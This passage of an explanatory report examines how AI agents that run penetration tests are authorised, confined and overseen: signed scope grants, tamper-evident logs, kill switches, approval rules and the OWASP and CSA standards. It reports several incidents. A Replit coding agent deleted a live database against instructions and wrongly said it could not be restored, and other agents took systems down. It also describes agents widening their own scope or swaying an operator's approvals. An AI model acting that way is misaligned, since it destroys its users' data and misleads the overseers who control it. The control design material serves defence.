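NIST wants the plan to state forbidden actions so clearly that nobody has to interpret them. This helps human testers, but it is more important for an agent, which may read an unclear rule in a way its operator never considered. PTES suggests proving access without taking data, for example with a picture of how a database is organised instead of the patient records inside it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, adds in *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026)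 that the operator should mask personal data in the model's prompts and in the logs.

NIST also suggests that testers carry a one- or two-page summary of what they may do, with the name of someone who can confirm it. Testers call this a "get out of jail free" letter. Two testers in Iowa were jailed in 2019 despite carrying one.

### The arrests at the Dallas County Courthouse

The Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computers and buildings. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the $75,000 contract named the Dallas County Courthouse and that the court administration's head of information technology had signed it. Goodin (2026) reported in *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* that the rules of engagement explicitly allowed lockpicking.

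Just after midnight on 11 September, the testers Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and reopened it by slipping a plastic cutting board through the gap. The alarm went off, and they waited for the police. *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), a filing from their later lawsuit, gives the fullest account of what followed, but only from their side. According to the filing, deputies read the testers' authorisation letter and telephoned one of the three court employees who had signed it. He confirmed that it covered the visit, and the deputies told the testers they could go.

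Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived, told them, "You realize this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property," and had them arrested. They spent about 20 hours in jail, and a magistrate set bail at $50,000 each. The first charges were burglary and possession of burglary tools. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and then dropped the case in January 2020.

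The sheriff's objection about the property had some basis. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's nonpartisan hearing summary, *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), records that other county offices shared the courthouse and that the sheriff's office guarded it. Nobody had told the county about the test. The courts then hired a law firm to investigate. According to the Associated Press, the firm concluded that the courts could probably manage security in their own areas of a courthouse, but that their authority over the rest of the building was unclear.

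The paperwork made things worse. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. During an earlier job in 2015, court officials had told Coalfire that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019. Court officials told the senators that tests outside business hours needed an approval that nobody had requested, while the testers' filing says that the rules allowed physical tests between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. The contract forbade forcing doors open, and Leonard thought using the cutting board broke that rule. KrebsOnSecurity repeats a report that one of the contacts named in the letter doubted that the men had permission to enter buildings at all.

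The testers were still not burglars, because they had relied on a signed letter from a state court system. The law firm found no deception by anyone. The testers sued the county and the sheriff for false arrest and defamation, among other things. In January 2026, days before the trial, Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), they wrote that the settlement confirmed that their work had been authorised.

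The settlement cleared DeMercurio and Wynn's names in practice, but it ended the case without a trial court deciding whether the courts could authorise the entry. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), a statement by their lawyer, describes the terms as payment in return for dropping the case. Leonard had insisted that only he could authorise the entry, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

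The court administrators were responsible for the court's records and assumed that this gave them authority over the building that held them. A hospital can just as easily assume that it has authority over a cloud company's machine because its records are stored there. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm would typically have accepted a list of addresses from a client's chief security officer, and that it was now asking when a lawyer should look first. The Iowa Supreme Court responded by requiring every such contract to have a lawyer's review and the state court administrator's personal approval, with advice from sheriffs and others. It also banned testers from physically breaking in or entering after hours, which De Mercurio and Wynn say is the kind of testing that had revealed the critical flaws.

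### Who pays when a permitted test goes wrong

Permission makes a test lawful, but it does not determine who pays for damage. In a contract, a *waiver* stops the client from claiming for certain losses, a *limitation of liability* caps the amount that can be claimed, and an *indemnity* commits one party to cover the other's losses, including losses from third-party claims.

PTES and NIST favour different parties. Under PTES, the client signs a Permission to Test document accepting that tests can make systems unstable, and agrees not to hold the tester liable for crashes. NIST, which writes for the organisation under test, suggests that outside testers should take on some of the risk and may have to pay for damage. Clients and testing firms have to negotiate between these positions. GSA reduces the possible loss by requiring the system's owner to back everything up before the test.

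With an agent, the parties can also disagree about whose act caused the damage. Suppose the hospital has waived claims for crashes "caused by the tester", and an agent takes down the appointments server with a method that no person chose. The hospital could argue that the waiver covers only people, and an insurer might argue the same about a policy that covers mistakes by the firm's employees. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore advises that both the services agreement and the insurance "must explicitly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions". A contract could do this by treating everything the agent does as an act of the testing firm. It should also cover changes a provider makes to the model during the test.

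XBOW cautions that liability may still depend on the jurisdiction, the approved scope, the operator's decisions, the tool's settings and the safeguards in place. That is fair, but XBOW sells such tests and has an interest in leaving room to blame the customer's choices.

The outside laboratory did not sign these clauses, so it could still claim for damage to its server. An indemnity from the testing firm would let the hospital recover what it has to pay, if the firm has the money. The main reason to ask for insurance as well is that the firm may not be able to pay.

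### Standing permission in a bug bounty

Some organisations give permission to strangers in advance. In a *bug bounty*, an organisation publishes rules and a list of systems that anyone may test, and pays for useful reports. Many programmes include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

IBM (2025) defines good-faith research in almost the same words as the Justice Department's charging policy, but adds IBM to the list of those the researcher must avoid harming. The department's policy does not affect a system owner's own legal claims, so the owner uses a safe harbour to promise not to bring them against good-faith researchers. IBM cannot make that promise for anyone else, and a researcher who goes from IBM's systems into a supplier's loses the safe harbour's protection.

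HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a companion to an older one for conventional software. Organisations that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims. It covers only AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. It therefore protects people who test a bank's chatbot, for example, but someone who uses an AI agent to test the bank's website has to rely on the older safe harbour and the bank's own rules.

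HackerOne has also changed its code of conduct to deal with AI tools. *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), part of the documentation for the AI testing tool pwnkit, called this "the first major platform response" and predicted that others would follow. The audit found 590 programmes open to a logged-in researcher on 6 May and collected each one's record, including whether it offered a safe harbour. It concluded that an autonomous tester now has to obey a written conduct policy and avoid spoiling a programme for the next researcher, as well as find flaws. HackerOne also changed its terms for customers that month, and in its *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) it promises not to train shared models on a customer's data without consent.

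Standing permission is riskier than a signed contract when the tester is an agent. Nobody at the organisation knows the agent is coming, and each programme has its own list of systems and rules. A person who works on one programme for a week will probably read them, but an operator who points an agent at fifty programmes probably won't, and has to rely on software to keep the agent within each programme's limits.

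### A permission that software can check

In many tools, the scope exists only as text in the model's instructions, and a model can misread or ignore text. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, argues that ordinary code in the harness should enforce the scope instead. The September paper proposes five properties that a harness needs before anyone can rely on it in a real engagement:

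- **Evidence grounding:** the harness reports a finding only if code outside the model accepts the evidence for it.
- **Non-destructive claim reduction:** if the evidence supports only part of a finding, the harness keeps that part and drops the rest.
- **Computed severity:** a fixed formula rates a flaw by the damage the test demonstrated, and records the possible worst case separately.
- **Enforced authorisation:** the harness refuses any action outside a signed grant.
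- **Tamper-evident accountability:** the harness records every action in a log that shows whether anyone has changed it.

For the fourth property, the client's permission becomes a small file, the grant. It names the client, the operator, the engagement, the systems and the most dangerous kind of action allowed. The harness lets the agent take an action *a* on a target *t* only if every part of this condition holds:

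```
verify(A, σ, K_iss)  ∧  nbf ≤ now ≤ exp  ∧  fresh(nonce)
  ∧  aud(A) = self  ∧  (t, a) ⊑ A  ∧  (t, a) ⊑ cfg
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∧ | "and" |
| A | the grant |
| σ | the digital signature on the grant |
| K_iss | the key for checking signatures by the issuer, here the hospital |
| verify(A, σ, K_iss) | the signature is genuine and nobody has altered the grant since |
| nbf, exp | the times at which the grant starts ("not before") and expires |
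| now | the present time |
| fresh(nonce) | the grant's one-time number is new, so nobody is reusing an old copy |
| aud(A) = self | the grant is for this copy of the harness and no other |
| (t, a) ⊑ A | the target and the action both lie within the grant |
| cfg | the operator's own settings for this run |
| (t, a) ⊑ cfg | the target and the action also lie within those settings |

The last two conditions let the agent narrow the grant but never widen it. Suppose the hospital's grant covers servers 1 to 50 and the operator's settings cover servers 20 to 60. The agent may touch only servers 20 to 50, because a target has to be on both lists. If the agent persuades the operator to add servers 61 to 100, or changes the settings itself, it still may not touch any server above 50, because the grant stops there. Only a new grant with a valid signature could extend that limit.

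This protection depends on who holds the signing key. The version dos Santos tested uses one shared secret key to create and check signatures, so a testing firm that holds it could sign its own permission and the harness would accept it. Dos Santos recommends using a key pair instead, with the client keeping the private key that creates signatures and the harness holding only the public key that checks them.

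The condition also has no term for a grant the client has withdrawn. Dos Santos handles this separately, with a list of cancelled grants and short expiry times. Without that list, a hospital that withdrew permission on Monday could still be under test on Friday.

### Six tests and one failure

dos Santos tried the idea on NeuroSploit, an open-source testing tool. He wrote the tool himself, as the paper discloses, and nobody independent has repeated the tests. They need no language model, because they check only whether the code behaves as specified.

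NeuroSploit accepted a valid grant, refused one that dos Santos had altered and one signed with the wrong key, and flagged an expired one. When the operator's settings included a machine outside the grant, the tool removed that machine from the list.

In the sixth test, the main target was outside the grant. NeuroSploit should have refused to start, but it began gathering information about the target and logged the start of the engagement as allowed. The tool applied the grant to the list of machines its agents could visit, but it did not check the address the operator had given it at the start.

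An operator could have caused this failure by mistyping one digit of an address, and the target would then have been a stranger's machine. The failure did not involve a clever or disobedient model. dos Santos rates the property as only partly achieved and says the first fix the tool needs is a check on the main target.

Reporting a failure in one's own tool makes the five successes more believable, but five is still a small sample. The paper's longer list includes harder cases, most of which dos Santos has yet to run, such as websites that redirect the agent elsewhere, domain names that start pointing to a different machine during the test, and addresses written in unusual forms to get past a filter. Dos Santos also admits that NeuroSploit only partly confines the commands its agents write. The grant can stop only actions that pass through the check, so the Cloud Security Alliance also asks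 for filters on outgoing traffic.

dos Santos looked for a signed grant in four other research systems and found none described. Some tools do have simpler scope filters, such as the controller in the autonomous version of PentestGPT. A filter of this kind can keep an agent on the list, but it cannot show that the client approved the list.

### A log that shows tampering

NIST advises testers to record the time, tool and commands for everything they do, partly so they can answer accusations that a test caused a failure. But a testing firm accused of damage has a reason to edit its own records, so an ordinary log file may not convince anyone.

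NeuroSploit links its records in a chain, using a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes completely if the data changes at all. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H( r(i) ∥ h(i−1) )
```

Here r(i) is record number *i*, H is the function that computes the fingerprint, ∥ means "joined to", and h(i−1) is the fingerprint of the previous record. If somebody deletes record 40, record 41's fingerprint no longer follows from record 39's, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see where it breaks. The tool passed its tests for altered and removed records, and it logs refusals as well as actions.

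Someone who controls the whole file can still defeat this by changing record 40 and recomputing every later hash, which leaves the new chain consistent. To prevent this, the harness has to send a recent hash at intervals to a place the firm cannot change, such as an outside timestamping service. If the hospital holds the hash from midnight, the firm cannot alter earlier records without the hospital finding out. dos Santos has designed this step but not built it, so the tested log protects against small edits but not against someone who recomputes the chain.

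Checks on the chain can show only that nobody has changed the log, not that its entries are correct. In the sixth test, the log recorded an unauthorised probe as allowed, and that false entry would pass every check.

### A supplier's subdomain at two in the morning

Suppose the hospital's grant covers every name that ends in "hospital.example". Overnight, the agent searches the public directory of internet names and finds "rota.hospital.example", where staff book their shifts. The hospital owns the name, but the name leads to a software supplier's server, which also holds the rotas of forty other clinics.

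Reading the directory did not touch the supplier's machine, but opening the login page would, so the harness has to check permission before the agent connects. If the grant had listed each server by name, the harness would block the new one because it was not listed. The broad grant allows the name, but the harness can still block the connection if the grant also lists the hospital's IP addresses and the code requires both to match, because the supplier's address is not among them. The harness has to repeat this check at every connection and after every redirect, since a name can later point to a different address. dos Santos includes a newly discovered subdomain among the cases that a harness must refuse, but it was not one of the six tests he reports.

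All these checks compare the server with a list, and none of them can show who owns it. If the supplier's server used one of the hospital's addresses, both checks would pass. Public records might not help either, because they often name the cloud company that rents out the machine rather than the business that uses it.

The harness blocks the connection, the agent carries on with other targets, and the tester calls the hospital's contact in the morning. The contact may well say, "That's our rota system, go ahead." The Iowa court officials reasoned the same way about the courthouse. The hospital's proper role is to identify the supplier and read the contract between them. If the contract already allows security tests, the supplier has consented within its limits. Otherwise, somebody has to ask the supplier for permission.

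Only the supplier can weigh the risk to the forty other clinics, and it may agree to less than the hospital wants. It could offer two nights of testing on a copy of the system filled with invented staff records. It may also need permission from its own cloud company. If the supplier agrees, the best solution is a second grant that covers only this server and is signed by the supplier. The software would also accept a wider grant signed by the hospital, but the hospital has no right to give that permission.

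If the supplier refuses or never replies, the server stays out of scope, and the testers list it in their report as untested. The hospital can ask for the results of the supplier's own security tests or, when the contract comes up for renewal, insist on a right to test.

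## Running an exploit on a live system

The hospital's signed authorisation allows the testers to attack the appointments server, but it doesn't settle whether they should run a particular exploit on it at eleven on a Monday morning, when the waiting room is full. When the hospital signed, nobody knew which flaws the testers would find or what exploiting them might break.

### What can go wrong

Testing can harm a live system even when everyone behaves well. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, give several examples. A large network scan can slow down important services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a web form, can change records or delete whole tables. An exploit that works may also copy private data out of the system. At the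 hospital, the booking page could freeze, appointments could disappear, or patient records could end up on a tester's laptop.

The damage can also spread to other systems. The appointments server may store passwords for the laboratory or payroll system, and whoever controls the server can read them.

Even an exploit that breaks nothing can cause trouble by setting off alarms. If the hospital's security staff don't know about the test, they may take the server offline to stop what looks like a real attack, and patients lose their appointments anyway. If the staff do know, they may mistake a real intruder's traffic for the testers' and ignore it.

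A tester who finds a flaw without exploiting it avoids many of these harms, but searching for flaws also carries some risk. NIST's guide to securing industrial control systems describes a case in which someone inventoried a chip factory's network with a *ping sweep*, which only checks whether a machine responds at each address. A control system froze, and the factory lost $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. In another case, consultants hired to test a gas company's office network strayed into a part connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the company could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

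Those accidents involved people using simple tools, but AI agents have since caused accidents too. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to change nothing. Astra, which sells autonomous penetration tests, mentions other agents that deleted databases or took systems offline, and notes that they all had valid permissions. A scope filter would not have prevented this damage, because the agents were working on systems they were allowed to access.

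### Reversible actions, irreversible consequences

Testers often classify actions by whether they can be reversed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (November 2026) has three classes: read-only, externally reversible and irreversible. Whoever runs a test must declare the most dangerous class it permits. If they declare nothing, the whole test is treated as irreversible and stricter rules apply.

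The hospital cares about the consequences of an action, which these classes don't describe. Restarting the appointments server takes two minutes, but a patient who fails to rebook an urgent scan in that time may wait weeks for another slot. Restoring last night's backup reverses a deletion but also erases every booking made this morning. Even reading a patient's file, which changes nothing on the server, can send a copy to the model's provider, and the hospital then cannot be sure that every copy will be deleted.

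Before approving an exploit on a hospital system, the tester needs to know how long a repair would take and what would happen to patients in the meantime. An agent might estimate the repair time from backups and system records. The effect on patients depends on what the hospital is doing that day, which the hospital's contact is most likely to know.

An agent's opinion about whether an action is reversible is weak evidence. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but the restoration worked. That mistake caused some unnecessary alarm. If an agent instead wrongly told a tester that a deletion was easy to reverse, the tester might approve it.

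Agents also combine actions, and a chain of actions can be more dangerous than its early steps suggest. For example, an agent might read a settings file, find a password, log in to the database and then change a record to prove that it can. A person who approves one step at a time sees three fairly harmless requests before the dangerous one, and by then has a reason to let the agent finish. For the riskier kinds of test, the Cloud Security Alliance requires approval before the first step runs, and that approval must match the worst action the chain could reach.

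This rule works well for chains the agent has planned in advance. It is harder to apply when the agent decides each step after seeing the result of the last, because almost any chain could then end in an irreversible action. In practice, the harness should block irreversible actions outright, so that the worst action the agent can reach is milder and the person can approve the chain on that basis.

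### How small risks add up

A person who approves exploits one at a time can also lose track of the total risk. If each action has the same chance *p* of causing an outage, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one outage in *n* actions is:

```
P(at least one outage) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n actions pass without an outage. If *p* is 0.2%, an illustrative figure that would seem acceptable in most approval requests, the chance of at least one outage is 18% after 100 actions, passes 50% at action 347 and reaches about 86% after 1,000. An operator who approved all 1,000 requests one by one would have accepted that 86% risk without being asked about it.

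This problem is rarely as severe for human testers, because they run far fewer exploits. An agent working through the night could take 1,000 actions by morning. To keep the total risk below 5%, each action would need a risk of about 0.005%, or 1 in 19,500. If each action carried a 0.2% risk, the agent would have to stop after 25 actions.

Real actions are not fully independent. Suppose one server in 500 crashes when it receives a certain probe and the other 499 never do. Sending the probe to 1,000 servers picked at random gives the 86% risk. Sending it 1,000 times to one server picked at random gives a risk of only 0.2%, because a server that survives the first probe will survive the rest. Dependence can also increase the risk, for example when each action uses up a little memory or disk space, making the last hundred actions riskier than the first hundred.

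The calculation is rough, but it changes what a person should approve. It is more useful to approve a limit on the total risk for the night, and have the harness track risk against it, than to judge a thousand times that a single exploit run is probably fine.

### The OWASP standard

The fullest public rules on when an agent may run an exploit are in OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, or APTS. OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. It released version 0.1.0 in April 2026, and OWASP still listed that version as the latest on 21 November. The project's public repository, OWASP's *APTS*, divides 173 requirements into eight domains:

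| Domain | Requirements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Keeping the agent to the permitted systems and hours |
| Safety controls | 20 | Rating impact, limiting damage, stopping and rolling back |
| Human oversight | 19 | Approvals, escalation and operators' qualifications |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | What the agent may do alone at each of four levels |
| Auditability | 20 | Logs, evidence and records of decisions |
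| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Prompt injection and attempts to widen the scope |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | The model's provider and how it handles data |
| Reporting | 15 | Checking findings and disclosing what the test covered |

The requirements also fall into three cumulative tiers. The 72 requirements in Tier 1 should ensure that a product stays in scope, stops immediately on command and keeps a record. Tier 2 brings the total to 157 and adds tamper-proof records and findings that outsiders can verify. Tier 3 includes all 173 and is meant for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous testing.

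Tiers describe how well controlled a product is. A separate scale of four levels describes how much its agent does alone:

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Assisted | Runs one technique at a time | Chooses the target, the technique and its settings |
| L2, Supervised | Chains techniques within one phase of the test | Watches in real time, changes proposals and approves at gates |
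| L3, Semi-autonomous | Carries out a whole attack within set boundaries | Approves categories of action in advance and handles exceptions |
| L4, Autonomous | Runs campaigns against several targets and adapts its strategy | Reviews the work periodically and handles escalations |

Astra advises buyers to label each system as critical, production, non-production or unknown, and to use the label to set both the lowest acceptable tier and the highest acceptable level. The hospital might allow L4 on a copy of the booking website but only L2 on the real one.

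### When the agent must ask

OWASP requires the product to rate the possible impact of its actions on the target's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under OWASP's three-stage escalation rule, the agent may take some actions automatically, needs approval for riskier ones, and may not take the riskiest at all. At the hospital, reading the server's version number might be automatic, running the known exploit might need approval, and anything that overwrites patient records might be forbidden.

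The harness blocks any action in the prohibited stage, whatever the agent or operator decides, so a tired operator cannot let one through. But OWASP puts the three-stage rule in Tier 2, so a product that meets only Tier 1 does not need to have it.

OWASP requires approval before the agent acts at autonomy levels L1 and L2. At higher levels it does not require approval for every action, and an agent may run a whole campaign without intervention. But Tier 1 requires a human decision before irreversible actions, and the title of that requirement, unlike that of the approval rule, does not limit it to the lower levels. Someone must also authorise the level of autonomy and renew that authorisation. For L3 and L4, OWASP requires a check that the agent cannot escape its confined environment. This is a Tier 3 requirement, so a semi-autonomous product that meets only Tier 2 may never have had that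 check.

A reviewer may not be available to answer an approval request. OWASP requires a time limit on each decision and a safe default if the time runs out. According to Astra, the limit for decisions about exploits and lateral movement is 15 minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a design in which the agent pauses before using a particular function. An application then shows the reviewer the function's name and the exact values the agent wants to use. The application holds the credentials needed to continue, so the agent keeps waiting if the reviewer doesn't respond.

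Waiting is usually, but not always, the safe default when nobody answers a request for approval. Suppose an agent has paused the appointments program to replace one of its files and then asks permission for the next step. If the agent simply waits, the program stays down, so the safe default is to put the old file back and restart the program. OWASP has requirements for pausing without losing the state of the test and for tracking and reversing changes. A tester can avoid the problem by preparing a way to undo the changes and asking for approval before making the first one.

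### Stopping, and counting the risk

The operator must be able to stop an agent while it is acting. OWASP's *Implementation Guide* recommends a two-phase *kill switch*. Within 5 seconds, the agent stops starting new work but may finish requests under way. Within 60 seconds, the switch forcibly stops anything still running. Letting requests finish can be safer than cutting them off, because a half-finished database update may do more harm than a complete one.

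The Cloud Security Alliance requires the switch that stops an agent to work outside the agent's decision-making, so that the agent cannot choose whether to obey. Because the switch could still fail, an independent evaluator must actually operate it and record separately that someone gave the order, that it arrived, that the software enforced it and what effect it had. If the connection to the people overseeing the test fails, the agent must suspend its attacks until the connection returns.

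OWASP's Tier 2 also includes a cumulative risk score to account for many small risks adding up. The score falls over time, and the *Implementation Guide* recommends resetting it to zero after four hours in which the agent adds no new risk. That makes sense for strain on a server, which can recover overnight, but less sense for the chance of an outage at some point in the test. An agent that took 250 actions, each with a 0.2% chance of causing an outage, would have a 39% chance of causing at least one. If it did this four times, waiting four hours between batches, the total risk would reach the same 86% as before, even though the score started from zero each time. The hospital should ask for a second count that covers the whole test and never resets.

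OWASP's approval rules mostly concern whether somebody decides, and less often how the screen presents the choice. jorgeraad (2026), in *Disclosure and Mitigation of AI Influence on Operator Decisions*, pointed out that a record can show "operator approved" when the screen had highlighted one choice and played down the safer one. OWASP accepted the resulting proposal in May, but only as advice that does not affect whether a product conforms. Even when the screen presents the choices fairly, approvers may not pay attention to it.

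### What conformance is worth

OWASP has no certifying body and requires no outside audit, so a company may assess its own product and publish the result. Astra, which markets its product as aligned with OWASP's standard, calls a claim of conformance without evidence "indistinguishable from marketing claims".

The Cloud Security Alliance describes APTS as an early-stage draft. The Alliance's own standard is stricter about independent evaluation, but it addresses a different question, whether a client can rely on a test's results. The Alliance says its certification will not show that a product is safe to run. Nobody can obtain the certification yet because the supporting documents do not exist. The contributors the Alliance features all work at Terra Security, another company that sells AI penetration tests.

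Neither standard offers evidence that products which follow it cause fewer outages. For now, they are mainly useful as lists of questions for buyers. For example, a hospital can ask a testing firm to press the kill switch during a trial and time how long the agent takes to stop.

### Professionals and agents on a university network

The best evidence about agents on a live network comes from a December 2025 study by Lin and colleagues. Ten security professionals and several AI agents tested the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in use. Each professional was paid $2,000 and asked to work for at least ten hours. Professionals and agents worked from the same kind of machine, and the professionals also had a student-level account.

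Lin's team built an agent harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models that work in parallel. One version came second overall, behind one professional and ahead of nine, and 9 of the 11 findings it submitted were valid. A second version came seventh, with 55% of its findings valid, while most of the professionals made no false reports. Two of the other agents refused the task, and one stalled while mapping the network.

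The study's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so on this evidence the better agent was hardly cheaper than a person.

A member of the research team watched every agent session in real time and could end it by killing the agent's process, shutting down the machine it ran on or cutting that machine's network connection. These monitors were computer science students trained by the university's IT department. The department's own staff, who knew about the test, watched the network and approved by hand some flagged actions that the defences would normally have stopped.

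Lin and colleagues saw no agent or professional go out of scope or do anything unsafe, such as causing an outage, locking accounts or permanently destroying data. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If each session had a 10% chance of causing an outage, there would still be about a 35% chance of seeing none in ten sessions. The agents were also monitored and the IT staff cooperated, so the result gives little idea of how the same agents would behave with nobody watching.

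The models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the best. Researchers have mostly tested their successors on simulated networks, like AISI's ranges, where an outage harms nobody. Newer evidence from live systems is less controlled. Astra reports that autonomous testing products have reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard, but the leaderboard counts successful reports and omits any servers that crashed during testing. The intrusion at Hugging Face was an accident rather than a study. Together, these cases show that agents can now exploit live systems at scale, but they don't provide an accident rate that a hospital could put into the formula above.

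### Reporting a flaw without exploiting it

The university study also had an awkward incentive. Lin and colleagues scored each finding partly on how hard the flaw was to detect (DC) and how hard it was to exploit (EC):

```
exploited:      technical score = DC + EC
only verified:  technical score = DC − 0.2 × EC
```

A tester would have earned 10 points for exploiting a flaw that scored 5 on both measures, but 4 for confirming it and stopping there. The researchers wanted to measure skill, and exploiting a flaw takes more skill than confirming it. But a hospital that paid its testers by this formula would give them a financial incentive to take risks with the appointments server.

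Testers can often confirm a flaw with little risk. For example, to check whether a server will run an attacker's commands, they can send it a command to look up a unique internet name that they control. If the lookup arrives, the command ran, without changing anything on the server. Some commercial testing products work this way. But a harmless signal may not persuade a busy IT manager, and it cannot show how far an intruder could go afterwards.

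The computed severity that dos Santos proposes gives each finding two scores, so that a careful tester does not make a serious flaw look minor. Both start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that rates flaws from 0 to 10:

```
demonstrated severity:  sev_d(f) = min( g(f), cap(ℓ_d(f)) )
potential severity:     sev_p(f) = g(f)
```

Here *f* is the finding, g(f) is its CVSS score, and ℓ_d(f) is how far the tester got. The cap is the highest score that this much evidence can support, and "min" is the lower of the CVSS score and the cap.

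| What the tester demonstrated | Highest demonstrated score |
|---|---|
| Reached the flaw, but obtained no data | 6.9 |
| Read data | 8.9 |
| Changed data | 9.4 |
| Ran their own code on the machine | 10.0 |
| Crossed into another system | 10.0 |

Suppose the agent types a quotation mark into the hospital's login page and receives a database error. The error suggests that SQL injection is possible, but the agent stops there. A flaw that let an attacker read and change every record without a password would score 9.1 under CVSS version 3.1, so that is the potential severity. The demonstrated severity is the lower of that score and 6.9, the cap for reaching a flaw. If the agent then read one invented test record, the demonstrated severity would rise to 8.9 and the potential severity would stay at 9.1.

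The hospital can use the higher number to decide how urgently to fix the flaw and the lower number to see how much the testers proved. It does not have to let anyone extract patient records for the report to treat the flaw as serious.

dos Santos's own worked example, also a database error on a login page, does not quite fit the formula. There he calculates the starting score from the harm demonstrated so far, which is none, and describes the result as low. Under CVSS 3.1 it is exactly 0.0, and since a cap can only lower a score, the demonstrated severity would also be zero. The formula works only if g(f) reflects the full possible harm, as in the hospital example. But dos Santos also wants evidence for every value that goes into g(f), and a tester who stops early has no evidence of the full harm. Somebody has to judge it.

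The idea is also largely untried. Dos Santos describes an archived run of his tool against a public practice website. The run produced 27 findings, none of which contained the CVSS values that the formula needs.

Some flaws are still worth exploiting, because the attempt can show whether a firewall blocks an attack that looks possible in theory, or whether a chain of minor flaws gives access to the patient records. Testers can often find this out on a copy of the system, if the hospital has an accurate one. If it doesn't, the only way to find out may be to run the exploit on the real server at a quiet hour, with a backup ready and the hospital's contact on the phone.

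### A team that can halt the test

The law requires some organisations to let testers attack their live systems. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial authorities choose banks, insurers and other firms that must undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, normally at least every three years. The testers imitate the methods of real criminals or hostile states and attack the live systems behind the firm's critical services. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks.

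The firm's defenders do not know about the test, since part of its purpose is to see whether they notice it. A small *control team* inside the firm manages the test. If the defenders detect the testers, the control team has to step in before the false alarm leads to an emergency shutdown.

In exceptional circumstances, the leader of the control team can suspend the test without waiting for the authority's approval if the test threatens to damage data or equipment or to disrupt critical services. The danger may be to the firm, its suppliers, its trading partners or the financial sector. If the test cannot otherwise continue, the leader can, as a last resort and with the authority's prior approval, turn it into a more limited exercise in which testers and defenders work together.

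Under this arrangement, the power to stop the test belongs to someone who understands the business and is not trying to break in. A tester may see only that a payment server has become slow, while the control team may know that salaries go out that afternoon. The hospital could do the same on a small scale by giving this power to one manager who knows both the clinic's timetable and the test plan.

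The DORA rules suit human testers, who discuss their plans with the control team and need hours or days to carry them out, so a phone call is fast enough to stop them. An agent could run hundreds more commands while the phone is ringing. A control team overseeing an agent therefore needs its own kill switch, and needs to have tried it out before the test begins.

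## Checking whether a new finding is real and serious

Unlike the known hole in the appointments server, the odd behaviour that a tester noticed in the appointments program has no public description or severity score. Suppose the agent investigates it. It logs in as an invented patient, changes a number in the web address, and sees a second invented patient's appointment. It then reports a critical flaw that lets anyone with an account read every patient's appointments.

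### Five questions about one finding

That report makes several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

| Question | What software can settle | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reproduce? | Whether the recorded steps give the same result again | Flaws that appear only sometimes, or are too dangerous to trigger twice |
| Can an attacker reach it? | Whether the steps work from a given place with a given account | Whether the real system has the same settings as the test copy |
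| Is it already known? | Whether public records list it for this version of the product | Private reports, and one flaw described in two ways |
| How serious is it? | A score, once someone has supplied the inputs | What the owner and its patients stand to lose |
| Is it outside what the test allowed? | Whether the agent's connections stayed within the scope | Who is responsible for the faulty product |

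Software can do most of the work of reproducing a finding. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a fixed list of steps and expected results that a competent outsider could follow without the agent. If the flaw concerns who is allowed to see what, the tester must also show that the same request fails for a control account, because the page might be public on purpose. Having the agent search for the flaw again is no substitute for following the fixed steps, because it may miss a flaw that is still there.

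Reachability depends more on the real system. Sims, in *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, points out that dangerous-looking code may belong to a feature that is switched off, or receive input that another part of the program has already made safe. An agent with access to the live system can test these possibilities. An agent with only the source code needs somebody to tell it how the hospital has set up the product.

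Anthropic had trouble recognising known flaws even in its own records. In November 2026 it lowered several totals on its public dashboard, mainly because many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings.

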